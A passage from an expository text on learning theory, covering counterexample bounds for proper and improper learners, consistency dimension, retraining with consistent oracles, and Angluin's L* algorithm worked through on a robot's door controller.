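If the code can have any length, the dimension is still 1 and the improper learner still needs only one counterexample. The proper learner tries the codes in order of length, which gives it only a bound that depends on the target.

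On a continuous domain, patching may never end. Suppose a single nail sticks out of the floor at one exact point, and every submitted simulator must contain exactly one nail. The adversary always reports that there is no nail at the predicted point. The learner's predictions form a countable list, but the floor has uncountably many points, so the learner never tries some of them. If the real nail is at one of those points, all the reports are true and the counterexamples never end.

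These numbers can rise or fall when a planner chooses the tests. If the simulator predicts that no code works, the robot never types anything, so the builders see no exploits and the door stays shut. With a proper simulator, the robot types the predicted code each time, so each failed attempt is also a step in the search for the right code.

On a floor where one of 1,024 tiles gives way, staying proper does no harm. The simulator may mark a sound tile as weak, but the planner avoids that tile, so the robot never produces the counterexample that would show the mark is wrong. The robot fails only when it steps on the tile that really is weak, and that failure identifies the target at once. A proper learner may therefore face up to 1,023 counterexamples from an adversary but only one exploit from a planner.

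### A vote can produce an impossible model

Braverman and colleagues use the ranking of several items to show what can go wrong with improper models. Suppose a simulator predicts which of any two crates is heavier, and its builders know that the order of three crates from heaviest to lightest is ABC, BCA or CAB. Two of the orders place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. The majority model therefore predicts that A is heavier than B, B is heavier than C, and C is heavier than A, which is impossible. This is the Condorcet paradox, which can also occur when people vote on three or more options. Braverman and colleagues expect a user to reject such an answer as a hallucination.

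A planner could exploit this cycle. If the robot earns a point each time it swaps a crate for a heavier one, the simulator predicts unlimited reward for going round the cycle. The halving bound still holds, and with only three candidates it allows just one counterexample. So the cycle can lead to one absurd plan, but it doesn't add to the number of repairs.

Braverman and colleagues have other reasons for wanting proper models. Companies usually update a system by changing the parameters of a fixed architecture, which keeps it inside its class. Running a single candidate also takes less computation than running a vote, which matters when a large model answers many queries. In some classes, such as linear models, people can read the size of a parameter as the importance of a feature. For these reasons, they keep the learner proper and restrict how the environment may choose its counterexamples.

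For rankings, a proper rule does nearly as well as the vote. If any order of the crates is possible at the start, the builders can sort the crates by their average position in the surviving orders. Grünbaum's theorem about cuts through a centre of gravity gives a bound for this rule. With $k$ crates, each order corresponds to the region of a $k$-dimensional cube where the coordinates are in that order, and these regions all have the same volume. The surviving orders together fill a convex region, and the coordinates of its centre of gravity are in the same order as the average positions. If the submitted ranking has two crates the wrong way round, the correction therefore eliminates at least $1/e$ of the surviving orders.

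For ten crates, this gives at most

$$\frac{\ln 10!}{-\ln(1 - 1/e)} \approx 32.9,$$

so the limit is 32 counterexamples, compared with 21 for the majority vote. Staying proper costs little here, whereas on the keypad it raises the limit from 1 to 9,999.

### Consistency dimension

The consistency dimension helps explain this difference. Let $H$ be the model class and $S$ the set of models the builders may submit, which contains $H$. For a proper learner, $S = H$.

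A function $B$ is $n$-consistent with $H$ if, for any $n$ inputs, some candidate agrees with $B$ on all of them. The candidate may differ for different sets of inputs. The consistency dimension of $H$ with respect to $S$ is the smallest $n$ for which every $n$-consistent function belongs to $S$, or infinity if no such $n$ exists.

Suppose a keypad has only four possible codes, and let $B$ be the function "no code works". For any three codes, the candidate in which only the fourth works agrees with $B$ on those three, so $B$ is 3-consistent. It is not 4-consistent, because in every candidate one of the four codes works. A proper learner may not submit $B$, so the consistency dimension is 4.

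Adding just $B$ to the allowed models lowers the consistency dimension to 2, from 10,000 when there are 10,000 codes. No candidate has two working codes, so a 2-consistent function has at most one and is therefore either a candidate or $B$ itself.

For thresholds, the consistency dimension is 2 even if the learner is proper. A function that is not a threshold predicts that the gripper drops some load but holds a heavier one, and no candidate agrees with it on both loads. Chase and Freitag showed that when the consistency dimension is 2, a learner can reach the optimal bound, $\mathrm{Ldim}(H)$, using only allowed models. Staying proper therefore doesn't worsen the optimal bound for the gripper's builders. For the crates, the consistency dimension is 3, because any impossible set of pairwise comparisons contains a cycle of three crates.

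### When the allowed models are enough

Let $d$ be the Littlestone dimension of $H$ and $c$ its consistency dimension with respect to $S$. Chase and Freitag proved that a learner who may submit only models from $S$ has a uniform bound exactly when $d$ and $c$ are both finite. If $M$ is the smallest number of counterexamples that such a learner can guarantee, then for finite $d$ and $c \ge 2$

$$\max(d,\; c - 1) \;\le\; M \;\le\; c^d - 1.$$

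The mistake tree gives the lower bound of $d$, whatever functions are submitted. For the lower bound of $c - 1$, the adversary picks a function $B$ that is $(c-1)$-consistent but not in $S$. Such a function exists because the consistency dimension would otherwise be smaller. Every submitted model differs from $B$ on some input, and the adversary returns that input with $B$'s answer. After $c - 1$ such reports, at least one candidate still fits them all. If $c$ is infinite, the adversary can make the game arbitrarily long.

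For the upper bound, Chase and Freitag show by induction on $d$ that $c^d$ queries are enough. If $d = 0$, there is only one candidate, and the learner submits it. For larger $d$, there are three cases:

- Some input splits the candidates into two groups that both have a dimension below $d$. The learner assumes that the target is in one group and searches it with at most $c^{d-1}$ queries. If that fails, it searches the other group. The total is at most $2c^{d-1}$, which is no more than $c^d$.
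- There is no such input, so for every input exactly one answer leaves a group of dimension $d$. Let $B$ be the function that always gives this answer. If $B$ is in $S$, the learner submits it, and any counterexample leaves a group of dimension at most $d - 1$. The total is at most $1 + c^{d-1}$ queries.
- The function $B$ exists but is not in $S$. It then fails to be $c$-consistent, so there are $c$ inputs on which no candidate agrees with $B$ throughout. Each candidate differs from $B$ on at least one of them. The learner sorts the candidates into $c$ groups according to where they differ. Every group has a dimension of at most $d - 1$, and searching them one after another takes at most $c \cdot c^{d-1} = c^d$ queries.

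For the keypad, $d = 1$ and the two bounds are equal. Both are 9,999 counterexamples when $c = 10{,}000$ and 1 when $c = 2$.

Some classes do need about $c^d$ queries. In an example adapted from Chase and Freitag, a warehouse has 10 aisles, each with 10 racks of 10 shelves, and one shelf holds a parcel. A scanner can check a whole aisle, a rack or a single shelf. Each candidate predicts a detection in one aisle, on one rack in that aisle and on one shelf of that rack. The Littlestone dimension is 3 and the consistency dimension for a proper learner is 11, so the upper bound is 1,330 counterexamples. The adversary can force 999 by always reporting that the predicted shelf is empty. An improper learner can start with a simulator in which the scanner detects nothing. It then needs at most three counterexamples, because each one reveals at least the aisle, the rack or the shelf.

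For other classes, the exponential bound is far too high. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, found a better one that uses the strong consistency dimension, $K$. Its definition also covers functions that give answers for only some inputs: $K$ is the smallest $n \ge 2$ for which every $n$-consistent partial function can be completed to an allowed model. They proved that

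$$\max(d,\; K - 1) \;\le\; M \;\le\; 4dK \ln(2K).$$

In the warehouse, $K$ is 1,000, so the lower bound alone gives the 999 counterexamples. For ten crates, $K$ is 10. Any nine comparisons from a cycle through all ten crates fit some order, but adding the tenth creates a contradiction. The dimension $d$ is at most 21, so the upper bound is about 2,500 counterexamples. Chase and Freitag's formula gives about 10 billion, while sorting by average position needs at most 32. The general bounds are mainly useful when nobody has found a rule that suits the class.

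### Allowing a few more models

If a proper learner has no bound, the builders can let it use some models from outside the class. Chase and Freitag suggest allowing every function that is $(d+1)$-consistent with $H$. By definition, this lowers the consistency dimension to at most $d + 1$, so the learner can guarantee that it will see at most $(d+1)^d - 1$ counterexamples. On the keypad, this adds only the model in which no code works.

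The larger set has the same Littlestone dimension as the original class, $d$. The class $H$ can't shatter any tree of depth $d + 1$, so every such tree has a path whose $d + 1$ answers fit no candidate. Every allowed function agrees with some candidate on any $d + 1$ inputs, so no allowed function can give those answers either, and the larger set can't shatter any such tree.

For an infinite class, a uniform bound requires the builders to allow every function that matches some candidate on each finite set of inputs, even if the function is outside the class. If the code can have any length, "no code works" is such a function, because there is always a longer untried code.

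Another option is to let a small number of candidates vote. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a learner can limit counterexamples to a constant multiple of $d$ while submitting only such majority votes. The number of voters depends on the class but not on how long the game lasts, so running the vote takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed for a single candidate. By contrast, Hanneke and colleagues knew of no simple description of the functions that the standard optimal algorithm submits. A small vote can still produce an impossible ranking, as three voters did with the crates.

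### Retraining on all counterexamples so far

Teams with a large simulator usually can't poll the candidates or compute dimensions. They have a training procedure that takes the counterexamples and returns some model that fits them. Assos and colleagues call such a procedure a consistent oracle. Their learner has access to the class only through the models that the oracle returns, and the oracle may return any candidate that fits.

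If the team always deploys the newest refit, the number of counterexamples has no limit that depends only on $d$. On the keypad, retraining on all counterexamples can produce 9,999 wrong codes in a row. Suppose instead that the team keeps its old models and, after the first two refits fail, trains a third and deploys the majority vote of all three. Each model predicts a different code, so the vote predicts that no code works. The next counterexample must be the working code, and every later refit gets it right. Voting reduces the limit from 9,999 counterexamples to 3, without any knowledge of the class.

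Assos and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule. It takes a weighted vote of past refits, lowers the weights of those that were wrong, and adds new refits from time to time. They proved that the rule makes at most $C^d$ mistakes for some constant $C$, even if the class is infinite. They also proved a bound of roughly $4^k$, where $k$ is the length of the longest chain of thresholds in the class. They did not work out $C$, but *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* estimates it at $e^{200{,}000}$, a number with about 87,000 digits.

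The same paper has a simpler rule that makes fewer than

$$16 + 16^2 + \dots + 16^{2d}$$

mistakes, which is on the order of $256^d$. The rule uses unweighted votes and trains only on the inputs where it made mistakes. Following a fixed schedule, it sometimes uses its newest refit alone and sometimes the vote of its last 16, 128 or more stored refits. When a vote is wrong on an input $x$, the rule keeps half as many models as voted, choosing only models that were wrong on $x$, and deletes the other voters.

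Every later refit must be right on $x$, because the mistake on $x$ is now in the training data. So $x$ separates the stored models from all later ones, like the root of a mistake tree. As mistakes accumulate, the stored models support deeper trees. But these models all come from a class of dimension $d$, so the mistakes must stop before the trees become deeper than $d$.

The paper also proves that no rule of this kind can guarantee fewer than $3^d$ mistakes. A weaker lower bound of $2^{d+1} - 1$ has a short proof. Suppose the adversary contradicts the learner $2^{d+1} - 1$ times in a row, and each time the oracle returns any function that fits. The oracle has then returned at most $2^{d+1} - 1$ functions, and a class of that size has dimension at most $d$, as the adversary's choices must allow.

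| Littlestone dimension | Limit if the learner knows the class | Mistakes an adversary can force if the learner has only refits | Proven limit for voting over refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 271 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 69,903 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 17,895,695 |
| 10 | 10 | 59,049 | about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |

Better training procedures don't remove the exponential growth. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, let the learner make random choices and request the best-fitting candidate for any data, including invented answers to inputs it has not yet seen. They proved that an adversary can still force on the order of $2^d$ mistakes. In their construction, each new input lies in a region that the learner has almost no chance of finding in advance, so its earlier requests reveal nothing about the answer. They also showed that the learner can match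 the upper bounds for voting over refits with a much weaker procedure, which only reports whether some candidate fits the data, but the learner must use this procedure more often.

These lower bounds apply to a learner that must handle every class of dimension $d$. A team that understands its simulator can do much better. For example, the gripper's builders can always choose the refit in the middle of the remaining range. This keeps their limit at 10 for 1,024 margins, whereas the table gives 59,049 for dimension 10.

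The upper bounds give a team that retrains on all counterexamples so far a reason to keep the old models and let them vote. The guarantee requires every refit to reproduce all the reported answers exactly, which ordinary finetuning doesn't ensure. Voting also slows planning, because each prediction requires running all the voting models, and their number can grow with the number of failures. Even with voting and exact refits, the proven limit is too large to be useful beyond a dimension of 1 or 2. Assos and colleagues expect their method to finish much sooner in many cases, since a real training procedure isn't designed to pick the least helpful model.

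A team that wants to deploy a single candidate could draw one of the stored models at random instead of taking a vote. Assos and colleagues give a bound for this too, under which the share of wrong predictions shrinks over time. But the bound assumes that the adversary chooses the input before the learner draws the model. A planner searches the model the team has already drawn, so the bound doesn't apply. On the keypad, the planner would type whichever code that model specifies.

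### Known test inputs and imperfect classes

The exponential growth disappears if the team knows all the inputs in advance, for example because the robot will only handle objects from a fixed catalogue. The team can then use its training procedure to find every combination of answers that the class allows. It adds the objects one at a time. For each combination found so far, it tries both answers for the new object and checks whether some candidate fits.

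With $T$ objects and VC dimension $v$, Attias and colleagues show that this takes on the order of $T^{v+1}$ checks. The team can then run halving or the standard optimal algorithm on the resulting list. The gripper with 1,000 known loads requires about a million checks, after which halving makes at most 9 mistakes. The same method would be infeasible for a class with a VC dimension of 20.

Learning a threshold takes far fewer refits if the procedure returns a model instead of a yes or no. Suppose the team knows that some property decides which objects the gripper drops, but not how to order the objects by it. Attias and colleagues pick two undecided objects at random and request a model that predicts the gripper will hold one and drop the other. With a fixed positive probability, this model predicts "holds" for at least a third of the undecided objects and "drops" for at least a third. The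 learner uses a model that splits the objects this way, so a mistake settles at least a third of the undecided objects. The average numbers of refits and mistakes both grow only with $\log T$.

If the target is outside the class, the training procedure may find no model that fits, and the team then has to accept the one with the fewest errors. Learning theorists measure regret in this case, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single candidate. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, give a randomised learner whose expected regret over $T$ trials grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ times a factor exponential in $d$. The learner needs on the order of $T^{v+1}$ checks, far fewer than earlier methods needed.

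They also proved that a learner has to keep retraining. If it refits only $Q$ times in $T$ trials, with $Q$ much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$, its expected regret can be on the order of $T/Q$, even for classes of dimension 1. With a million trials and 100 refits, that is about 10,000 extra mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. If a team stops after a fixed number of refits, an adversary can make its extra mistakes grow in proportion to the number of trials.

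## Adding experiments of one's own: learning finite-state models

So far the builders have waited for a planner or an adversary to find the errors. They can also choose an input themselves, try it on the real system and see what happens. In Angluin's terms, such an experiment is a membership query.

For the gripper with 1,024 possible margins, experiments can replace all the counterexamples. The builders first try a load 512 grams above the rated weight, and each further test halves the remaining range. After ten tests they know the margin, so the first simulator they submit is correct. The gripper may still drop ten loads, but these are sandbags on a test bench instead of a customer's goods.

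The total number of queries hardly changes here. Chase and Freitag cite a proof that experiments can never lower it by much if the learner may submit any function, because experiments and submissions together always number at least a fixed fraction of the Littlestone dimension. Experiments help far more when the learner may submit only models from the class, and finite automata are the classic example.

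### A controller with hidden states

Suppose a robot has to pass through a door with a card reader. It can badge (b) or push (p), and it can see only whether the door is open. The controller works like this:

| State | Door | Next state after b | Next state after p |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked (start) | shut | unlocked | locked |
| unlocked | shut | unlocked | open |
| open | open | open | asleep |
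| asleep | shut | locked | asleep |

Pushing the open door closes it and puts the card reader to sleep. The next badge only wakes the reader, and a second badge unlocks the door.

This controller is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states $Q$, a start state $q_0$, a finite set of inputs $\Sigma$, a function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that gives the next state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence of inputs if that sequence takes it from $q_0$ to an accepting state. The controller's only accepting state is "open", so it accepts bp and rejects bpp.

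When a robot's log contains the full state, a single transition that the model predicts wrongly is a counterexample. The door's log doesn't include the controller's state, so each input to the learning problem is the whole sequence of actions since the last reset. A counterexample is a sequence after which the model wrongly predicts whether the door is open.

### Why counterexamples alone are not enough

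There are finitely many different automata with at most $n$ states, so a majority vote has a uniform bound. For two possible input symbols, Chase and Freitag bound the Littlestone dimension by about $n \log n$. But the vote may not correspond to any automaton of reasonable size. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that if the learner must submit automata of size polynomial in $n$, no polynomial number of equivalence queries is always enough.

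The proof uses what Angluin calls approximate fingerprints, which are inputs on which almost every candidate disagrees with the submitted model. If the adversary returns such an input as the counterexample, the correction eliminates the submitted model and hardly any others. On the keypad with one working code, the fingerprint of a simulator is the code it predicts will work. A class has the approximate fingerprint property if every submission of polynomial size has an input on which the fraction of candidates that agree with the submission is smaller than one over any chosen polynomial.

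Angluin built a family of target automata that are hard to tell apart using a small machine. In one instance, each target reads 100 pairs of 100-bit blocks and requires the two blocks in each pair to have the same bit at one chosen position. The position can be different for each pair, so there are $100^{100}$ targets. Each needs only 30,002 states, since it has to remember just one bit and its place in the input.

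Two kinds of input matter in the proof:

- In a matching input, the two blocks of every pair are identical, so every target accepts it.
- In a mismatching input, the two blocks of every pair differ in more than 25 positions. A target accepts it only if it happens to compare a position where they agree in all 100 pairs. At most $(3/4)^{100}$ of the targets do, or about one in 3 trillion.

Now suppose the learner submits an automaton with at most 3 million states. There are $2^{100}$ possible blocks, so from any state a huge number of them lead to the same next state, and some two of these differ in more than 25 positions. Replacing one with the other at that state doesn't change whether the automaton accepts the input. If the automaton accepts every matching input, the adversary can therefore replace the first block of each pair and get a mismatching input that the automaton also accepts.

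So the automaton either rejects some matching input or accepts some mismatching one. In the first case, the adversary's correction eliminates none of the targets, and in the second it eliminates at most one in 3 trillion. The adversary can therefore return about 3 trillion counterexamples. A majority vote over the same targets would need at most $\log_2 100^{100}$, or 664, counterexamples. Angluin's result therefore depends on the form of the submitted models, and she notes that the vote of the targets has no representation of polynomial size.

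Gavaldà (1994) proved the converse in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*. Every class without approximate fingerprints has a strategy that identifies the target with a polynomial number of equivalence queries, though the strategy may require a lot of computation.

Experiments alone are not enough either. A machine that accepts a single code of $n$ bits needs only about $n$ states, but a learner who can only try codes may need $2^n - 1$ attempts. If the learner may also submit "no code works", one counterexample reveals the code, but the learner has to see it. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no learner can identify automata with polynomially many queries if the teacher answers a wrong submission only with "no".

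### The L* algorithm

Angluin had already shown in 1987 that the two kinds of query work well together. Her algorithm, L*, keeps the results of its experiments in an observation table. Each row is a sequence of inputs that leads from the start to some state. Each column is an ending the learner adds to that sequence, and each cell records whether the machine accepts the combined sequence.

The upper part of the table contains the sequences that the learner uses to name states. The lower part contains every extension of these sequences by one more input. At the start, the only upper row is the empty sequence and the only column is the empty ending. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

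1. It fills the empty cells by running experiments.
2. It checks whether the table is closed, meaning that every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. If a lower row matches none of them, it leads to a state that the learner hasn't seen before. The learner moves that row to the upper part, adds its extensions below and returns to step 1.
3. It checks whether the table is consistent. If two upper rows have the same entries, they should still match after any one further input. If they don't, the learner has mistaken two states for one. It adds a column that tells them apart and returns to step 1.
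4. It builds a conjecture, with one state for each different upper row. The entries in a lower row show where the corresponding transition leads.
5. It submits the conjecture. If a counterexample comes back, the learner adds that sequence and all its beginnings to the upper part, and returns to step 1.

### A complete run on the door

The first table has the rows "no input", b and p, and the door is shut after all three. The table is closed and consistent, so the learner conjectures a one-state machine in which the door never opens.

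A planner would never refute this model, because no plan in the model gets through the door. Someone else has to refute it, such as a visitor who badges, pushes and walks in. The counterexample is bp, after which the real door is open.

The learner adds b and bp to the upper part. Now "no input" and b both have the entry "shut", but one push leaves the door shut in the first case and opens it in the second. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds p as a column. The first three rows below form the upper part:

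| Sequence | No ending | Ending p | State in the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| no input | shut | shut | A |
| b | shut | open | B |
| bp | open | shut | C |
| p | shut | shut | A |
| bb | shut | open | B |
| bpb | open | shut | C |
| bpp | shut | shut | A |

The second conjecture has three states. It treats the sleeping card reader and the locked door as the same state, since neither reacts to a push. According to this model, a robot that has to pass through the door twice can use the plan bppbp: badge, open, close, badge, open. The real door stays shut at the end because the second badge only woke the reader. The planner has found an exploit, which is the second counterexample.

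The 1987 rule would now add bpp, bppb and bppbp to the upper part. Only bpp leads to a new state, while the other two lead back to the locked door. In 1993, Rivest and Schapire found a way to avoid such unnecessary rows. They showed that a single ending taken from the counterexample is enough to make progress, and that a binary search can find it, according to *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (Isberner and Steffen, 2014).

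To find this ending, the learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the row for the state the conjecture has reached at that point. After two steps the conjecture is in state C, whose row is bp, so the replacement changes nothing and the door stays shut. After three steps the conjecture is back in state A, whose row is "no input", so only the ending bp remains, and it opens the door.

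The ending bp therefore has different results after bpp and after a reset, although the conjecture treats the two as the same state. The learner adds bpp to the upper part and bp as a column. The upper part of the new table has four rows:

| Sequence | No ending | Ending p | Ending bp | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no input | shut | shut | open | locked |
| b | shut | open | open | unlocked |
| bp | open | shut | shut | open |
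| bpp | shut | shut | shut | asleep |
| p | shut | shut | open | locked |
| bb | shut | open | open | unlocked |
| bpb | open | shut | shut | open |
| bppb | shut | shut | open | locked |
| bppp | shut | shut | shut | asleep |

Every lower row matches an upper one, and the third conjecture is correct. The run took two counterexamples and 17 experiments, including looking at the door after a reset.

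### At most n − 1 counterexamples

Learning an automaton with $n$ states takes at most $n - 1$ counterexamples. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove this for the version of the algorithm that uses binary search.

Any two upper rows differ in some column. The sequences that name them must lead to different real states, because if they led to the same state, each ending would give the same result after both. The upper part therefore never has more than $n$ rows.

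It remains to show that each counterexample adds a row. Let the counterexample be $w = w_1 \dots w_m$, and let $u_i$ be the upper sequence that names the conjecture's state after the first $i$ inputs. Consider the real machine's answers to the sequences

$$u_i\, w_{i+1} \dots w_m \qquad\text{for } i = 0, 1, \dots, m.$$

For $i = 0$ this is $w$ itself, so the answer is the true one. For $i = m$ it is $u_m$, and the answer is what the conjecture wrongly predicted for $w$. The answer must therefore change between $i - 1$ and $i$ for some $i$. For that $i$, the ending $w_{i+1} \dots w_m$ has different results after $u_{i-1}w_i$ and after $u_i$.

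In the old table, the row of $u_{i-1}w_i$ matched the row of $u_i$ and no other upper row. Adding the new ending as a column makes these two rows differ, so the row of $u_{i-1}w_i$ becomes a new upper row. The table starts with at least one upper row and can't have more than $n$, so there can be at most $n - 1$ counterexamples. The limit for the door is three, but the run needed only two because the first counterexample led to two new states.

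With $k$ possible inputs, the table has at most $n + nk$ rows and $n$ columns. The binary search adds about $\log_2 m$ experiments for each counterexample of length at most $m$. The number of experiments is therefore at most

$$n^2(k+1) + n\log_2 m.$$

This gives about 57 for the door and about 111,000 for a machine with 100 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of 1,000 steps. Under the 1987 rule, each counterexample can add 1,000 rows, so the limit for that machine is about 109 million.

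Isberner and Steffen warn that the binary search is tricky to implement and that people have sometimes disputed its correctness. For a newer algorithm called L#, Wissmann has settled the matter with a computer-checked proof. L# needs at most

$$(k+1)\,n(n+1) + (n+1)\lceil \log_2 m \rceil + 1$$

queries of both kinds together, or 112,111 in the same example.

For Angluin's targets with 30,002 states, experiments reduce the number of counterexamples from about 3 trillion to at most 30,001, and every submission is an automaton no larger than the target. But the learner may have to run 2.7 billion experiments.

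### Experiments for other model classes

Chase and Freitag have a general bound for learners that use both kinds of query. Let $d$ be the Littlestone dimension and $c$ the consistency dimension, which means that any function the learner may not submit conflicts with every candidate on some set of $c$ inputs. The learner then needs at most

$$\max(1,\, c-1)\cdot d + 1$$

tests and submissions in total. With submissions alone, their bound was $c^d$.

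Experiments save queries when the learner is not allowed to submit the function it would otherwise submit. The learner tests $c - 1$ of the $c$ conflicting inputs to find a group of candidates that contains the target, then searches only that group, whereas without experiments it has to search $c$ groups one after another. Each level of the argument therefore adds $c - 1$ queries instead of multiplying the number of queries by $c$.

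For the parcel in the warehouse, where $d$ is 3 and $c$ is 11, experiments reduce a proper learner's worst case from at least 999 counterexamples to at most 31 queries. On the keypad with 10,000 codes, experiments don't help a proper learner, because $c$ is 10,000 and such a learner can't guarantee using fewer than $c$ queries in total.

For automata with two inputs, Chase and Freitag show that $c$ is at most $n(n+1)$. If a function needs more than $n$ states, there are $n + 1$ sequences that all lead to different states. For any two of these sequences, some ending gives different results when added to each, and checking this takes two experiments. Doing so for every pair takes at most $n(n+1)$ experiments, and no automaton with $n$ states fits all the results.

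For four states this gives $c \le 20$, and counting the automata gives $d \le 17$, so the general bound is 324 queries. L* has a lower limit for the door, but its limit grows slowly with the length of the counterexamples, while the general bound doesn't depend on their length.

### Learning real software and machines

Engineers use automata learning on network protocols, smart cards and old software with missing documentation. Most of these systems give an output after every input, so engineers model them as Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions rather than states. The table then records outputs instead of "accept" and "reject".

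Real systems often produce fewer counterexamples than the limit allows. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) mentions earlier findings that in many practical examples a single input is enough to tell any two states apart. In those cases, if the table starts with a column for each input, closing it finds all the states without any counterexample. The door is harder because it takes two inputs to tell "locked" from "asleep".

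The number of experiments is usually the bigger problem. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, tested L# on models of components from ASML's lithography machines, which print computer chips. The largest model had 115 states, so learning it could take at most 114 counterexamples. They limited L# to a million symbols, counting each input and one extra symbol per test. L# had found only 27 states when it reached that limit.

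Most of the symbols in such runs go into checking the conjectures. No teacher who knows the system is available, so engineers run a suite of tests and treat any mismatch with the conjecture as a counterexample. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, point out that a suitable suite can prove a conjecture correct if the real system has at most a given number of extra states. But the suite grows exponentially with that number.

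Kruger and colleagues reduced the number of experiments by using knowledge about errors. In many protocols, every message after a fatal error produces another error, so a test can stop there. With this rule alone, the learner found 73 of the 115 states within the budget. When it also received a complete description of which sequences cause errors, it learned the whole model with an average of 8,368 symbols. For 18 implementations of the security protocol TLS, with 6 to 16 states each, the learner's first conjecture was correct when it had a complete description, so there were no counterexamples.

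Kruger and colleagues extracted these descriptions from models they already had, and they consider complete ones unrealistic to obtain for TLS or the ASML components. For TLS, a cautious description written by hand from the public specification also reduced the number of experiments. But a wrong description can be worse than none. When they derived descriptions from randomly generated logs and the learner treated every sequence listed as an error as a real error, it ended with an incorrect model in 87% of runs. As with a target outside the model class, the danger is that the learner never tests the sequences that would expose the mistake.

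### Conditions for running the experiments

L* assumes that the builders can reset the real system, because every experiment begins in the start state. Restarting a program is easy, but putting a robot and a room full of objects back in place can take longer than the test. Rivest and Schapire also developed a version that works without resets. It uses a sequence of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has reached.

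The same experiment must also give the same answer every time. If the door sometimes sticks, one cell of the table may be wrong, and the learner may then add a state that doesn't exist. Repeating the tests helps but takes many more experiments. Dengler and colleagues studied machines whose outputs are fixed but whose response times vary at random. By an inequality they cite, it takes 185 measurements of a transition to be 95% sure that the measured distribution of response times is nowhere off by more than 10 percentage points.

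Repeating every experiment in the table that often would require many resets and measure the transitions near the start state far more than necessary. Dengler and colleagues therefore learn the automaton first, then use it to plan a route that passes through every transition often enough with the least total effort.

Finally, the experiments have to be safe. To complete its table, L* tries every input in every state it has found, including inputs that no sensible planner would choose. This is harmless when the system is a copy of a program on a test computer, but a robot arm might break something. The builders could forbid dangerous sequences, but then the learner would have no evidence about what follows them. If the planner can still choose those sequences, it may find its next exploit there.

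## Who picks the exploit and what the report of it contains

Builders who cannot run their own experiments depend on others to find errors, and the number of repairs can vary greatly with who finds them. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from one of 100 numbered lockers. Each candidate simulator places the parcel in one locker, so the candidates are singletons, like the keypad codes, and the Littlestone dimension is 1. The builders submit only these candidates, so that every update stays within a fixed architecture.

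If the simulator places the parcel in locker 7 but the parcel is in locker 12, the simulator is wrong about exactly two lockers. A report that locker 7 is empty eliminates one candidate, while a report that locker 12 holds the parcel ends the search.

| Source of the reports | Report in this case | Counterexamples in total |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | locker 7 is empty | up to 99 |
| Random checks of the lockers | either one, with equal probability | fewer than 2 on average |
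| Checks in numerical order | locker 7 is empty | at most 1, if the builders submit locker 100 first |
| A helpful colleague who knows the answer | locker 12 holds the parcel | at most 1 |

Checking the lockers in numerical order always returns the lower of the two numbers. Builders who know this start with locker 100, because the lower number is then the parcel's locker.

### Sources that treat model and target alike

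Braverman and colleagues call a source of counterexamples symmetric if its choice doesn't depend on which of two candidates is the submitted model and which is the target. Let $\mathrm{CE}(h, c)$ be the input that the source returns when the model is $h$ and the target is $c$, or the probability distribution of that input if the source is random. The source may also take the earlier submissions into account. It is symmetric if, for every history and every pair of different candidates,

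$$\mathrm{CE}(h, c) = \mathrm{CE}(c, h).$$

Any source that goes through the inputs in a fixed order and returns the first disagreement is symmetric. If the order runs from simple to complicated inputs, it always returns the simplest counterexample. A source of random counterexamples works the same way, because drawing at random from the inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree is equivalent to drawing a long random list of inputs and returning the first disagreement on it.

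The adversary in the table is not symmetric. It reports locker 7 when the simulator outputs 7 and the parcel is in 12, but it reports locker 12 when the simulator outputs 12 and the parcel is in 7.

### Why about two reports per dimension are enough

Braverman and colleagues proved that, for a finite class of Littlestone dimension $d$, a proper learner facing a symmetric source needs at most $2d$ counterexamples on average. They model each round as a game. Let $V$ be the version space and $k$ its Littlestone dimension. The learner picks a model $h$ from $V$, an opponent picks a target $c$ from $V$, and the source returns an input $x$. The opponent scores a point if the candidates consistent with the report still have dimension $k$. Let $P(h, c)$ be the probability that the opponent scores, with $P(h, h) = 0$.

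Take any input $x$ on which $h$ and $c$ disagree. As in the proof for the standard optimal algorithm, the candidates that agree with $h$ on $x$ and those that agree with $c$ can't both have dimension $k$. So for each $x$, the opponent can score with target $c$ and model $h$, or with the two swapped, but not in both cases. A symmetric source chooses $x$ in the same way in both cases, and therefore

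$$P(h, c) + P(c, h) \le 1.$$

If the learner knew the probabilities with which the opponent picks its target, it could pick its model with the same probabilities. Every pair $(h, c)$ would then be as likely as $(c, h)$, so the opponent would score at most half the time.

The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem it doesn't need to. In a finite game, a player who chooses its probabilities first can guarantee as much as one who has seen the opponent's probabilities. The learner can therefore pick its model at random in a way that holds the opponent to one half, whatever the target is.

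Let $E(k)$ be the largest expected number of counterexamples still to come when the version space has dimension $k$. Each counterexample lowers the dimension with probability at least one half, so

$$E(k) \le 1 + \tfrac12 E(k) + \tfrac12 E(k-1), \qquad E(0) = 0.$$

This gives $E(k) \le E(k-1) + 2$, so $E(d) \le 2d$. For the parcel in the warehouse with aisles, racks and shelves, $d$ is 3, so the average is at most 6, whereas an adversary can force 999.

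The bound still holds if the target changes between rounds, as long as each new target fits all the reports so far. But the rule takes a lot of computation, because in every round the learner has to compute Littlestone dimensions and solve a game with one row for each surviving candidate. Running the rule also requires knowing how the source chooses.

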